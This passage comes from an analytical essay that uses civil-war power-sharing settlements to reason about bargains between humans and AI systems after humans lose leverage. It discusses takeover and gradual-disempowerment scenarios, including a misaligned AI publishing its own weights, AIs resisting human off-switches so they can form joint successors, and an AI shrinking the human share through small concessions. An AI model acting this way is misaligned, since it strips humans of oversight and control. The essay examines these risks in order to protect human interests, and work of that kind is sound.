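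Once humans have no leverage, their share depends on how much the AI cares about them. In the model, human welfare runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a fully independent AI sets the terms alone and values all the world's resources at 10 on the same scale. It would leave humans their fifth only if human welfare had at least 84 percent of the weight in its goals. The required weight rises to 98 percent if the AI values the resources at 100, and to 99.8 percent at 1,000. The exact figures depend on how one measures the two payoffs, and the required weight keeps rising only for an AI that always wants more. Still, these results are a reason to prefer a fixed minimum share to a weight in the successor's goals.

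Whether humans would lose their leverage is disputed. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term *gradual disempowerment* for a loss of human influence in small steps, without a takeover. States, economies and cultures have served people partly because they needed people's work and thinking. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, summarises the steps: AI systems replace workers and then managers, machine-made content reshapes culture, and government becomes an efficient bureaucracy without democratic participation.

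#### Labour

Labour would probably be the first source of human leverage to disappear. If machines could do every task, economists expect wages to fall to the cost of the computing that replaces a worker. The economics writer Noah Smith replies that well-paid jobs may survive even if AI is better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited and it will be used where it is most valuable. But he allows that if people or machines can turn energy into more computing, starving humans to build AI might be profitable. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expects people to go on caring about other people, which would keep some human work in demand. But that demand would come from other humans, so it would give nobody leverage over an AI.

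#### Taxes

*Position* (2026), which argues for taxing the use of AI models, compares a state that lives on AI income with a *rentier state*, which lives on oil and does not need to tax its people's work. Such a state has less reason to look after its citizens. The paper wrongly describes most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia is rich, and its rulers have given citizens public-sector jobs in return for political quiet. The example suggests that humans might live comfortably on AI income and still have little power over how it is shared.

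#### Votes

*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more hopeful. It discusses letting AI agents act through special companies with human owners, and it responds to the objection that this would speed up human disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. That is a good answer as long as elected governments still command the police and the army. The civil-war cases show that voting and representation can continue after they have lost their force. Tajikistan went on holding elections after the opposition had lost its army and its posts, and Tutsi members of Burundi's Assembly kept their seats after losing their veto.

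#### The power to disrupt

Humans might keep this leverage longest, since data centres need electricity, cooling and supplies that people can interrupt. It would last only until robots could run the supply chain. A merged order would also have good reason to remove it, just as governments want rebels to disarm.

*Why do we need social singularity?* points out that the gradual accounts all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalls, or if new tasks for humans keep appearing, humans could remain necessary for a long time. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, argues that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. He may be right about violence, but his argument gives less assurance that humans would keep their share, since an AI that wants ever more resources could use whatever humans hold.

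On balance, the civil-war evidence applies strongly to an AI merger. A weaker side's guarantees tend to last only a while after it stops being useful, and humans could lose their usefulness and their power to disrupt in the same period. A settlement that relied on human labour to protect the human share would expire once that labour was no longer needed, even if no one had set an end date.

### Few cases and different stakes

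The human evidence is also thin. Johnson's best result for lasting terms rests on about 22 settlements, and even careful analysis of them cannot show how a bargain would go between parties as different as humans and AI systems.

Human rulers also die, lose elections and change their minds, and a group can lose its share as a result, as the Malinke did in Guinea. An AI successor might keep the same goals for centuries, which would help humans if those goals included their share. But a long-lived ruler doesn't protect a settlement by itself. The man who signed Tajikistan's settlement spent the next two decades dismantling it.

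Enemies in a civil war usually share some idea of what each can lose. Goldstein argues that limits on war rest on this symmetry, because each side has civilians, cities and prisoners that the other could harm in return. An AI side might have no civilians, and its data centres might stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests publishing price lists that match each human city to a particular cluster of computers, adapting an idea the physicist Leo Szilard proposed in 1955. This would set penalties without creating any fellow feeling. In Burundi, serving together in a mixed army seems to have reduced prejudice among soldiers, but nobody knows whether anything similar could happen between humans and AI systems. Shared humanity guarantees little, however, as Rwanda shows. The bargaining models do not assume shared humanity, so its absence removes a possible safeguard but does not make a bargain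 impossible.

The AI case looks easier in one respect. Offices and commands are hard to split, but the parties could divide the resources of space in any proportion, and each side might give up what it values less, as in the AI Futures scenario.

But space is also a source of strength. Powell discusses bargains over such things, including the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground will be stronger in the next dispute. Fearon found that if strength rises smoothly with territory, the two sides never fight. The rising side asks for a little more each time, just enough to leave its opponent indifferent between yielding and fighting, and the opponent yields. If a small gain brings a sudden jump in strength, patient sides may fight over it. So if humans owned a quarter of space and an AI owned the rest, the human share could shrink through a series of small concessions, without a war,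 unless something stopped the AI from using its advantage. Space is easy to divide, which makes a deal easier to reach, but the deal would still need an enforcer, and control of the enforcer is as hard to divide as a presidency.

### What the record would advise

Johnson found that conflict ended far more often after settlements with lasting political guarantees than after temporary coalitions. The case for permanent terms is stronger for humans and AI than for rebels, because a temporary human share of power would expire when humans were least able to renew it.

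The strongest objection is that permanent terms have never really been permanent. Lebanon changed its ratio of seats after a war, and Burundi dropped the Tutsi veto after eighteen years of peace talks, war and coalition. People could still correct the settlements' mistakes, although slowly, and Bosnia still bars Roma and Jews from its presidency. If a successor AI could not depart from its terms, such a mistake might last as long as the AI did. Fixing a minimum share and leaving the rest open to negotiation would reduce the danger. But someone would have to consent to each revision on behalf of humans, and Burundi's ruling party has shown how easily a stronger side can choose who speaks for the weaker.

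Rebels did much better when their leaders got command posts than when the government only absorbed their soldiers. In an AI merger, the equivalent for humans would be some control over the body that enforces the settlement, not just a share of the resources it hands out.

Humans may be unable to use a place in the enforcer's command. Goldstein notes that AI systems could make decisions in nanoseconds, so a human commander would be approving actions long after they had happened. Humans could appoint an AI to sit for them, but they would have to be sure it was loyal, or they could end up with the equivalent of Burundi's *imperekeza*. They could instead insist on an off switch, but *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* warns that this could shut them out of the merger, because an AI that has to let humans shut down its successors can hardly form a joint successor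 with one that does not. Control over something slower, such as which chips the factories make, might suit humans better. It would give them a say in what the enforcer could become, but not in its day-to-day actions.

*Few excluded parties.* The settlements in Rwanda and Sudan showed how much damage armed people can do when a bargain leaves them out. An AI settlement could face more outsiders than any civil war has, because an AI can be copied much faster than a rebel army can be raised. In the AI Futures scenario, one of the misaligned systems publishes its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that any government with enough computers can run it.

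Adding parties to a settlement has drawbacks, as South Sudan's five vice-presidents showed, because each new party takes a share and may want a veto. A strategist would therefore include only those who could wreck the deal, which would leave out most people, as Tutsi civilians were left out in Rwanda.
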